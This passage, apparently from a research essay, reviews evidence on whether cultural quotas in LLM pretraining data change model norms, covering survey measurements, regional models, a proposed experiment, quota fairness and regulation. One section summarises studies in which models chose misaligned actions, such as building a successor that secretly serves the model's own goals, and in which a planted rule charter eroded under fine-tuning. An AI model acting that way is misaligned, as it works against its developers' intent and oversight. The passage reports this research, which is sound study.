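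Durmus and colleagues had found no such improvement, and neither had Wedgwood and colleagues for three of their four models. The format may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, so the task resembled predicting a public's opinions, and a question in Chinese suggests that the public is Chinese. Asking for a prediction also worked best in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests.

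In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary prose, which people ask chatbots for more often than percentages. They had 11 models write favourable, opposing and neutral passages on each of 14 topics, including immigration, gender and climate change, in each of 16 languages. They then used software to measure where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. If a model's neutral passages on immigration are closer to its favourable ones in Greek than in Korean, what it presents as neutral depends on the language.

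Language explained 62% of the systematic variation across the 74,000 passages, and the choice of model explained 12%. The models also shifted in similar ways from one language to another, so switching providers wouldn't remove the effect. But only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mainly because the requests were worded differently. Language therefore accounts for about 7% of all the variation.

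The shifts didn't follow the speakers' values either, matching survey data on cultural values no better than chance. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative than another. Amayuelas and colleagues translated their prompts only once, with a single model, so some of the apparent effect of Greek may come from the particular Greek phrases they used. Their results are good evidence that models aren't equally neutral in every language, but they give no reason to think that prompting a model in Greek makes it express views common among Greek speakers.

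### How steady the measurements are

Wording affects survey answers too. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models the ten questions behind the cultural map, with 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly or combative tones. Changing the tone alone moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units, as far as the distance between some countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings changed the answer that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given to the first version. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

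noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across random repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, meaning that noise was larger than the typical difference between models. This is a serious problem for ranking models by culture or detecting a small change after retraining, but less so for the claim that models share a lean. If all 12 models gave almost the same American-sounding answer, the spread between them would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, yet the lean would be obvious. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map landed in its self-expression half, so the shared lean held up.

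The other two models refused some questions. Llama 3.1 would not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, would not answer about national pride. Models tend to refuse the questions that divide societies most, so leaving out refusals can make a model seem less opinionated, or closer to everyone's views, than it otherwise would.

How a researcher selects a model's answers can matter even more than the wording. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) let a small Mistral model reason before answering and sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities. The mean squared difference between its answers and those of American respondents was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When the model instead always produced its most likely text on the same questions, the difference was 0.188. This was well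 over twice the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069) and outside the range of all the countries he compared.

A model's answers can match a population's on average but still combine in unnatural ways. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured these links between answers and compared them across populations. The human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95, while the Mistral model differed from Americans by 1.62 in the setting where its average answers matched theirs best.

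Answer order and forced choice can also distort these measurements. Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, cites two studies in which reordering the options changed how closely a model seemed to match a culture. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over as many as 24 orders for each question to guard against this, so their finding about Indian models doesn't depend on which answer came first. Forced choice is harder to correct for. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that the answers models choose from fixed options can differ from what they write freely.

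### Disagreement inside countries

A country's average can also hide differences in how closely a model resembles the people within it. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, Swedes were 0.09 closer to the models than Bulgarians were, the widest gap between any two countries. Protestants were 0.05 closer than Muslims, and people who were comfortable on their household income were 0.04 closer than those who found it hardest to manage. More educated people were also closer. The gap between women and men was only 0.01.

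Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. The gaps between countries barely shrank, so Swedes are not closer to the models simply because more of them are educated or well off. But a respondent's country explained only 7% to 28% of the variation in how close individuals were to a model. Adding 15 personal characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%, which leaves more than half of the variation among people who share a country and these characteristics.

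Across Europe, the personal characteristics were linked in much the same way to how well a model suited someone. So even if a developer added Bulgarian text until a model matched the Bulgarian average, the model might still suit educated, prosperous and less religious Bulgarians best.

Scores for individuals also favor models that choose the midpoint of a scale. If a country's people spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always picks the middle is an average of 1.2 steps from their answers, and one that always picks the same end is 2 steps away. Wightman and colleagues' formula gives the first model 0.76 and the second 0.60, although neither reflects how divided the country is. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to choose the midpoint, had the two highest overall scores. The researchers found that this tendency didn't explain the main differences between groups,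 but it makes the overall scores a poor way to rank models.

### From survey answers to ordinary tasks

Yao and colleagues also gave their Asian participants standard value questionnaires, but the answers only weakly predicted which values the same people put first in specific situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model that endorses respect for parents in a survey may likewise give quite different advice to a woman whose parents oppose her marriage.

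Agarwal and colleagues looked for cultural lean in writing assistance, a task people use models for. They asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

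Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, such as spices that "tell a story". The effect on the finished essays was smaller than these suggestions might imply. Essays written with Sarvam-M scored 0.575 for similarity to what Indians wrote unaided, compared with 0.559 for those written with GPT-4o.

The suggestions show an unhelpful default without relying on any survey, so they usefully support the claim that regional models can remain foreign in practice. They can't validate the surveys, because that would require comparing many models to see whether those with more American survey answers also make more American suggestions, and this experiment included only two.

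## Whether changing the corpus changes the model's norms

Sarvam-M probably suggested a barbecue for India's Independence Day because its pretraining text covered the American holiday far more often. Much of the case for quotas depends on explanations like this. They are plausible, but a model could also learn an American bias from its fine-tuning examples, or handle some cultures badly for technical reasons. Quotas are worthwhile only if changing the pretraining text changes the model's norms, and few experiments have tested that directly.

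### How far frequency explains what models write

The simplest evidence compares how often a culture appears in the training data with what a model writes about it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, could do this for OLMo-7B because its developers had published its pretraining data. They had the model finish sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would probably eat or wear, then used another model to pick out the foods and clothes. For each item and culture they calculated

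contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents mentioning the item

Roughly speaking, a document counted as linking a culture to an item if it mentioned the two close together and was mostly about that culture. When one culture's score for an item was far above the others', as Japan's was for miso soup, the researchers concluded that the model had memorised the association.

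Memorised associations accounted for 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes. Many of the other items were generic, such as T-shirts, which the model gave to more than half the cultures. Some came from a different culture, such as kimonos for Koreans. Cultures that appeared more often in the data had more memorised items, and some rare cultures had none. Some of this pattern may come from the method, since a culture that few documents mention has few chances to be linked to an item. The prompts named the culture, so the results don't show what the model assumes when the prompt doesn't name one.

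More text doesn't always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested whether models could pick out names of places, people and dishes from short passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of Western place names but only 81% of Arab ones. In English translations of the same passages, it found nearly all of both.

Models generally did best with Arab names that occur between 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web corpus. They did worse with very rare names and with names that occur more than a million times, many of which are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube", for example, is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". Models also had trouble with words that also occur in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script, and with names they store as a single token. Naous and Xu had to estimate frequencies from a public corpus because most developers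 don't release their data. Still, their results suggest that a larger quota of Arabic text wouldn't fix all of a model's problems with Arab culture, and that some of them need changes to how the model splits up words.

### Political and moral views

Political opinions are closer to norms than foods and place names are. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open models and measured how far the documents supported or opposed policies on eight issues, including migration and welfare. It then put 239 statements from European voting advice websites to the models. The positions in the models' answers correlated with those in the data at 0.88.

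This correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that a different corpus would produce a different model. The three pretraining corpora barely overlapped, yet the opinions in them were very similar, so none of the models had learned from a clearly different mix. The correlation mainly shows that the policies with the most support in the data also had the most support in the models. It is also imprecise because it covers only eight issues. If each issue counts as one observation, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98.

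*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this result. It compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three model families with American survey respondents and concludes that the partisan lean comes mainly from the tuning. The two findings may be compatible. Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's pretraining data, and 6.3 in its fine-tuning data. If other developers' fine-tuning data tilts the same way, tuning would strengthen a lean already present in the pretraining text.

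Local text may not be enough to produce local moral reasoning. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave models moral problems in six languages and searched for the training text behind their answers. The origin of the text varied considerably by language, and so did the models' verdicts, but their reasoning stayed much the same. Utilitarian arguments, which judge actions by their consequences, dominated in five of the six languages. The values that models associated with a language rarely matched those of its speakers. However, the search found little text that the models had reproduced directly, so it can't establish which documents shaped their reasoning.

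Comparing models from different countries doesn't settle whether their training corpora cause differences in their norms. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) found GPT-4 more individualistic than the Chinese model ERNIE Bot and attributed the difference to the training corpora. But the two companies also post-train their models differently, which could produce the same result.

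### Adding and removing regional text

Jiang and colleagues, who developed Marco-MoE, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters for another 10 billion tokens, with and without their regional web pages and synthetic multiple-choice questions. Adding this material raised accuracy from 62.3% to 63.5% on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages; from 60.1% to 61.2% on IndoMMLU, which covers Indonesia; and from 60.1% to 64.0% on TurkishMMLU.

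These gains are evidence that late changes to the data can add regional knowledge, but they don't show whether such changes affect norms, because the tests consist of exam questions with correct answers. The added material also included questions in the same format as the tests, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that format.

Practice of this kind can have a large effect. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, adapted models with just 12 examples from one Arab country and tested them on the customs of 13. Gemma 2 started at 34.6% on questions with three options, barely better than guessing. One training method raised its accuracy by an average of 22.8 points. The researchers also tested the model without numbered or lettered options, by checking whether it gave the correct ending of a statement the highest probability.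 The same training added only 0.7 points on that version.

Examples from Indonesia and the United States could match or beat Arab ones on the multiple-choice version. Almheiri and colleagues take this as evidence that cultural common sense carries over from one country to another. A simpler explanation is that Gemma had mostly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Practice with the question format may explain less of the improvement in Jiang and colleagues' model, which started well above chance, but their tests can't separate the effect of practice from that of new knowledge.

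The record is longer in Japan, where developers have both adapted foreign models and trained their own. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compares the results on three sets of questions about Japanese culture. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Japanese training | NIILC questions | JMMLU culture questions | JAQKET quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small share of original data | 30.7 | 71.6 | 27.5 |
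| Swallow 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with further training | 58.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Small share of original data | 35.4 | 84.3 | 48.4 |
| Bakeneko 32B | Qwen2.5 32B with further training | 32.3 | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B | Large share of original data | 52.0 | 81.9 | 68.2 |

Sarashina has less than a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5 32B but did much better on two of the three tests. Across all the models, cultural scores rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Adapted models followed roughly the same line as those trained on plenty of Japanese from the start. Mathematics and general knowledge scores depended instead on total computation in all languages.

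Adding Japanese text to a finished model therefore works almost as well as including it from the beginning, at least for cultural knowledge. But the line explained only 57% of the variation in scores. The models came from different companies, and for most of them Takase and Honda had to estimate the amount of Japanese training text from the languages the models produced when generating text at random. The same relationship may not hold for values, since Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian models were no closer to Indian values than general models were.

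Adding text from the right region can even do harm if it covers only one register. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports that further training on Québec French made eight of nine models worse at understanding regional expressions when the added text was all informal. A Québec quota filled with forum posts could have the same effect.

Developers can also remove text. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek filtered material reflecting views specific to the United States out of the data for its DeepSeek-V2 model, and that the model then did worse on alignment tests focused on the United States. The paper gives no figures and mentions no matching model trained on unfiltered data, so the filter's effect is hard to separate from that of DeepSeek-V2's other differences. A lower score could also mean either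 that the model no longer shared American views or that it no longer knew what they were. *MAPLE* did include a controlled test of removing a continent's news, but measured only how well models predicted news text.

### Attitudes planted in pretraining

The best evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's conduct comes from research on how AI systems themselves should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of mostly English web text, varying only the documents about AI from model to model. They told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it and offered two actions in each. In one situation, the model could build a successor that shared its developers' goals or one that secretly served the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the action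 the researchers considered misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers intend.

| Documents about AI in the training text | Situations covered by added documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents showing well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents were synthetic news stories, textbook chapters, fiction and other texts, and made up about 1% of the training text. Adding examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than removing bad examples, and the effect spread to situations the added documents didn't address. If cultural norms work the same way, adding text from underrepresented societies should do more than cutting text from dominant ones.

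The researchers then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The effect of the good examples therefore persisted through post-training. But the model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training, although it had behaved worse before, so developers can't assume that a shift they observe after pretraining will keep its direction.

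These results may overstate what ordinary web text can do. For each situation in the first column, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the good action, with reasons for rejecting the alternative. Few web pages explain at such length why grown children should live with their parents. The researchers also had the budget for only one training run per version, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

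A second set of experiments found that planted attitudes were fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trading routes. They continued training pretrained models, including one with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about AI dispatchers. In some versions the dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules, and in others they maximised profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

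When the motives later conflicted, the largest model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. Tests of cultural norms would therefore need to cover advice as well as survey answers.

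The fine-tuning data probably explains the difference between these two results. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that mostly concerned other risks, such as requests for dangerous information, so little in them contradicted the planted attitude. Fine-tuning may also do little to contradict what models learn about local customs, since Sahu and colleagues found little cultural content in the data for the later stages. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues created a similar gap by fine-tuning models on examples of only five of the seven rules in their charter. The largest model complied with the other two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Pretraining text can therefore teach models some norms that fine-tuning doesn't cover, though not reliably.

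Where later data does touch on a custom, a few examples might override whatever a quota achieved. A fine-tuning set could contain a few hundred American examples in which people split restaurant bills or move out at 18, even if nobody intended to teach a norm. The post-training method matters too. When Baines and colleagues replaced imitation of examples with reinforcement learning, the charter documents raised compliance by only 8 points in one model, compared with 34 under ordinary fine-tuning.

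One way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to give several pretrained models each other's fine-tuning data. Attitudes that a model keeps after the swap came from pretraining, while those that change with the data came from fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies this test to cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational choice) and concludes that they originate mainly in pretraining. Nobody seems to have applied it to cultural norms. Bhatia and colleagues, who showed how quickly fine-tuning changes a model's stances, left the contribution of pretraining to later research.

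Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning on opinion mixtures comes closest to a test of quotas. Models moved toward the group that supplied more of the answers, even on American survey questions that the training had not covered. Most of this shift happened as a group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and larger shares made little difference. If pretraining works similarly, a quota that raises a country's share of the text from 1% to 3% might hardly affect the model's opinions. But the study used explicit answers to survey questions, and its groups were Americans who differed in party, education or religion.

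Liu and colleagues also found that training examples generated by one model can transfer its leanings to another model, even when the examples contain no opinion questions. Synthetic text from an American model could therefore bring American norms into a corpus even if the text is only about Indonesian geography.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to have changed only the cultural composition of a pretraining corpus and then measured the model's norms. Researchers could adapt Tice and colleagues' design to do this. The Spanish text from six countries would be a good starting point because it would let researchers vary the country while keeping the language the same.

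Each model would train on 140 billion tokens. Half would be Spanish text that differs between models, and the other half would be the same selection of English text and code for every model.

| Version | Spain's share of the Spanish text | Mexico's share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proportions | 56% | 12% | Current practice |
| Halfway | 35% | 26% | To see whether norms shift in step with the shares |
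| Population | 15% | 39% | The quota under test |
| Random groups | About 56% | About 12% | To show the effect of reweighting alone |

For the random groups, researchers would divide the websites at random into six sets the same sizes as the six countries' collections, then reweight those sets as in the population version. This would change which websites dominate but leave the countries' shares roughly the same. If the model's norms changed as much as in the population version, the countries' shares could not explain the change.

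The population version needs about 27.6 billion tokens from Mexico, so the model would have to train on the 10.8 billion available about 2.6 times. To keep repetition equal, every version should use a random part of each country's text and repeat it 2.6 times. Researchers should also leave out synthetic text, have local readers check a sample of the country labels, and match the countries' texts by register, as the corpora built on the Brown plan did.

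Small models would take less compute to train but could miss a real effect. Baines and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion parameters didn't respond to any amount of their charter documents, while larger ones did. About 7 billion parameters would be a sensible minimum. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s to train a model of this size on 550 billion tokens, so 140 billion tokens should take about 5,100. Training each of the four versions three times, to measure chance variation, would take about 61,000 processor-hours, roughly as much as three of their runs.

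The researchers would then test each model in Spanish on local facts such as emergency numbers, with and without naming a country. They would also ask survey questions that Spaniards and Mexicans answer clearly differently, using several wordings, and request advice on the same subjects. If the models' default answers follow the proportions of the Spanish text, the probability of giving Spain's emergency number should be about 40 percentage points lower in the population version than in the web version. The difference should be smaller if the English text also influences the answer. Answers to prompts that name a country should barely change.

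Opinions should shift less, because people within each country disagree. Suppose 30% of relevant texts from Spain and 60% of those from the other five countries imply that grown children should live with their parents. The share of relevant Spanish-language texts implying this would then rise from 43% in the web version to 56% in the population version. An experiment could detect a 13-point shift. If shifts varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, 200 questions would measure the average shift with a standard error of about 2 points, before allowing for differences between training runs.

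Each model should go through these tests at three points: before any fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on a common set of Spanish instructions that implies no particular country, and after fine-tuning on the same set with 2% of the examples changed to follow the conventions of Spain. If the population version kept its norms after the common set but lost them after the altered one, quotas would work only for developers who also checked their fine-tuning data. If emergency numbers changed but opinions didn't, there would be little reason to use quotas to influence values, and labels or prompts might correct the facts more easily.

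Researchers with less money could train the first 90% of each model on web proportions and create the four versions only in the last 10%. Tice and colleagues got most of their effect by adding documents that late. This would take about 20,000 hours with three shared starting models. It would also test the more practical option for developers who already have a trained model.

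## Who should set the quotas

The experiment on Spanish text would take 39% of its text from Mexico because 39% of the six countries' people live there. Counting every country equally would reduce Mexico's share to 17%. The experiment can show how either share affects a model, but people would still have to decide which is fair.

### Four ways to count

Four imaginary countries share an official language but have different emergency numbers. Country A is rich and publishes a lot, B is larger and poorer, most people in C speak other languages, and D is small and rich.

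| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 million | 100 million | 150 million | 10 million |
| Speakers of the shared language | 40 million | 90 million | 60 million | 10 million |
| Share of all text written in the language | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of all reading, by where the text comes from | 70% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| People who think grown children should live with their parents | 20% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

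The next table shows how a corpus in the shared language would divide under each target, with text counted either as written or as read. The last column gives the share of relevant texts in favour of living with parents, assuming each country's writers hold the same views as its people.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Most frequent emergency number | Texts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per country | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Four-way tie | 45% |
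| Per person | 13% | 33% | 50% | 3% | C's | 63% |
| Per speaker | 20% | 45% | 30% | 5% | B's | 56% |
| Per text written | 60% | 25% | 5% | 10% | A's | 33% |
| Per text read | 70% | 20% | 2% | 8% | A's | 29% |

Equal weight per country gives each resident of D fifteen times the weight of a resident of C. The United Nations General Assembly likewise gives every state one vote, and defenders of this rule say that small countries would otherwise be ignored. That is a good reason to include enough text for a model to learn D's customs, which could take only 5% of a large corpus. It is a weaker reason to give D's opinions as much weight as C's when a question names no country.

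Setting quotas by population is closest to one person, one vote, but 90 million people in C don't speak the shared language. The 60 million who do would have to fill C's half of the corpus, so each of them would count 2.5 times as much as a speaker in A. They may also differ from the rest of C. If most are educated city dwellers and only 60% of them favour living with parents, the share of texts in favour falls from 63% to 53%.

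Setting quotas by number of speakers works well for facts, because the people most likely to ask a question in a language are its speakers. B's emergency number is right for 45% of speakers, C's for 30% and A's for 20%. But if people in A ask questions three times as often as everyone else, 43% of questions come from A, and its number becomes the best default. A company that weighted countries by its own users could therefore favour the society that already dominates the web. Any single number would still be wrong for most people in this example, so a chatbot should ask where the person is or list several numbers.

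Counting the text people write describes the language as it exists, while counting the text they read describes what reaches them. The designers of the British National Corpus partly took the second approach when they set aside 25% of its written part for imaginative writing because of its cultural influence. In the example, counting by reading gives A even more weight, because people in B and C read novels from A. Those readers chose the novels, which is an argument for counting this way, but someone in C may enjoy a novel in which the children leave home at 18 without thinking that her own should.

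### Resembling people and speaking for them

A corpus can be representative only in the statistical sense, meaning that it resembles the population. An elected representative may be older and richer than her voters, but they gave her the authority to act for them and can take it away. The Mexicans whose forum posts fill a quota never agreed to speak for Mexico, and nobody can vote them out. So even a perfect sample of Mexican opinion would not give a model authority over Mexicans who disagree with the majority.

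Supporters of quotas can reply that the authority to set them could come from the process used to adopt the sampling frame. Some governments have convened citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence and debate a question before making recommendations. An assembly in Mexico could decide how to divide Mexico's quota among regions, languages and kinds of text. But it would have no authority over Spain's quota, and no existing body has a clear mandate to divide a corpus between countries.

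Country quotas also favour the group that already dominates a country's publishing. Suppose a minority makes up 15% of a country's people but writes 3% of its web text. If a quota triples the country's share of a corpus from 2% to 6%, the minority's share rises from 0.06% to 0.18%, while the majority's rises from 1.94% to 5.82%. The model learns much more about the country, but almost entirely from text written by the majority.

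Developers could give the minority its own stratum. A share proportional to its population would be 0.9% of the corpus, fifteen times its original share, if that much text exists. But someone would have to decide which minorities to recognise and who belongs to them, and a government that denies a minority exists is unlikely to include it.

Yao and colleagues faced similar choices when they recruited people in four Asian countries. They judged whether someone belonged to a culture by several facts, including nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and the person's own view. They tried to recruit people from a range of regions in China and from a range of ethnic groups in Singapore. Their estimates of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its subgroups, so these decisions affected the results.

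### Norms that many people reject

A representative sample of texts includes norms that many people consider wrong. If most of a country's texts present it as normal for daughters to inherit less than sons, a model trained on a representative sample of those texts will learn that norm.

The best reply is that a model can know a norm without endorsing it. A lawyer can explain an unequal inheritance custom without approving of it, and a woman who wants to contest her brothers' claim needs advice from someone who understands the custom. On this view, the pretraining text should cover the norm, and post-training should determine whether the model recommends it. The shipping experiments by Baines and colleagues suggest that this separation is possible, since their models could still describe a charter's rules after fine-tuning had largely stopped them from following those rules.

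The separation is harder to maintain when the user hasn't asked for an opinion. If a man asks the model to draft his will and it leaves the house to his eldest son, it has applied the custom without stating a view. Testers would have to check documents like this will as well as answers to direct questions. Someone would also have to list the norms that a model should know but not follow, and a sampling frame can't supply that list.

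### Averages that fit no society

With equal weight per country, 45% of the texts in the example favour living with parents, but the figure in each country is either 20% or at least 60%, so a model that matched the corpus exactly would not match any country. Similarly, if diners tip nothing in one country and 20% in another, advice to tip the average of 10% is wrong in both.

Pretraining alone is unlikely to produce that advice, because the two countries' texts contain two common answers and few cases of 10%. Later training is a more likely cause. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey answers, the models tended to shift toward the middle option on questions with a scale. On other questions, they gave one or two popular answers. On average, the models used little more than one option per question, whereas people used 3.61. One model's most frequent answer about attending religious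 services was an option that only 6% of people had chosen.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping both answers available, so that a model can explain that tipping customs differ and ask where the diner is. This won't work for every request, because a short story about a family dinner has to be set somewhere, and a model that asked about every custom first would be tiresome to use.

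### What laboratories and governments decide now

Developers now choose the proportions, mostly by comparing test scores, and seldom explain whose norms they want a model to learn. DeepSeek, for example, filtered contentious material shaped by regional cultures out of the data for DeepSeek-V2.

China's rules come closest to regulating the proportions. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, requires several sources for each type of data, treats text in one language as a type, and sets a minimum share of 1% for each source. Read literally, the standard allows at most 100 sources per language.

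The same agency's companion standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), counts each domain name as a source, so a large web crawl would contain millions of sources. However, it also counts a whole open dataset as one source, and the test for the 1% rule refers to open datasets, so developers can presumably count a crawl as one source too. Under either reading, the minimum applies to suppliers of text rather than societies, so a developer could satisfy it with two publishers in Beijing.

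Developers who use foreign data must also combine it with a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same training batch. Neither standard gives a figure. According to the translators of the companion standard, the Chinese word for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The rule works like a quota for domestic text as a whole, with no separate shares for China's regions or ethnic groups.

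The companion standard mostly restricts content. Developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and discrimination by ethnicity, gender or age. If a tenth of the posts on a regional forum demean women, a developer must leave out the whole forum, even if it accurately records how people there talk. The standard also includes a test that checks that models don't refuse ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, customs and ethnic groups. China thus chooses some norms directly instead of relying on a sample for them.

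Both documents are recommended standards, though officials can use the companion standard when they register AI services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

The European Union requires disclosure but sets no cultural quotas. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must describe the languages in the data, and its regional or demographic features where that information is relevant and easy to obtain. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. One of the Commission's aims is to help companies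 that build on a model assess how diverse its data is.

Readers can't tell from the form whether a developer met a quota, because the Commission doesn't require developers to report the exact mix of sources. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The list of domains doesn't cover public datasets that someone else compiled, so a developer who uses a Common Crawl snapshot only has to identify the snapshot. A reader could learn that a model was trained on Spanish text but not whether 15% or 56% of it came from Spain.

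The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

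California also requires only a high-level summary. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law, and on 18 November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to suspend enforcement against it. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws requiring dataset transparency won't make companies accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. A published sampling frame would reveal some of those reasons.

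### Communities that control their own data

Speakers of a language can also keep control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in 2018 to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It developed a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it shares data with partners who respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori. The licence controls access and use but sets no quota for training data.

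This arrangement can improve political representation at the expense of statistical representation. If Māori speakers withhold their best material, a general model will learn about them from tourist websites and outsiders' books. The British National Corpus had a similar problem when rights holders refused permission. But a community that can refuse can also bargain over payment, how a developer may use the text, and even its share of a corpus. It still has to decide who can bargain on its behalf, since a broadcaster and a Māori teenager in Auckland may want different things.

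Other projects have given communities a smaller role. Native speakers set the filters for the crawled part of BigScience's ROOTS corpus, but the project had no quotas for them to set. Yao and colleagues let participants choose which situations best revealed their culture's values by rating each question for importance, distinctiveness and realism. Participants answered only the questions that scored at least 4 on all three. But they chose from a list that an American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had helped narrow by removing questions that seemed unrealistic or didn't involve values.

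### Questions of fact and questions of value

Some of these disagreements depend on facts that researchers could collect. Usage records could show where people are when they ask questions without naming a country, and so which default would be right most often. Surveys of readers could replace guesses about what people read. Researchers could test whether a model can learn about a norm without endorsing it by adding descriptions of an unequal inheritance custom to one of two otherwise identical corpora, training a model on each, and comparing the wills the models draft. Members of a minority could judge whether a model describes them better after training with a separate stratum for their texts.

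Evidence can't determine whether a resident of D should count as much as fifteen residents of C, whether widely read authors deserve extra weight, or whether a community may withhold text that would make a model more accurate. It also can't determine when a model should set aside a majority's view of women or minorities.

In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) wants evaluators to describe the range of values a model expresses without declaring which values it should have. When she tested Google's PaLM model on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, its answers were closest to those of Russians and Vietnamese and furthest from those of the Dutch. A Dutch reader and a Russian reader could both accept that measurement and still disagree about whether Google should have changed the model.
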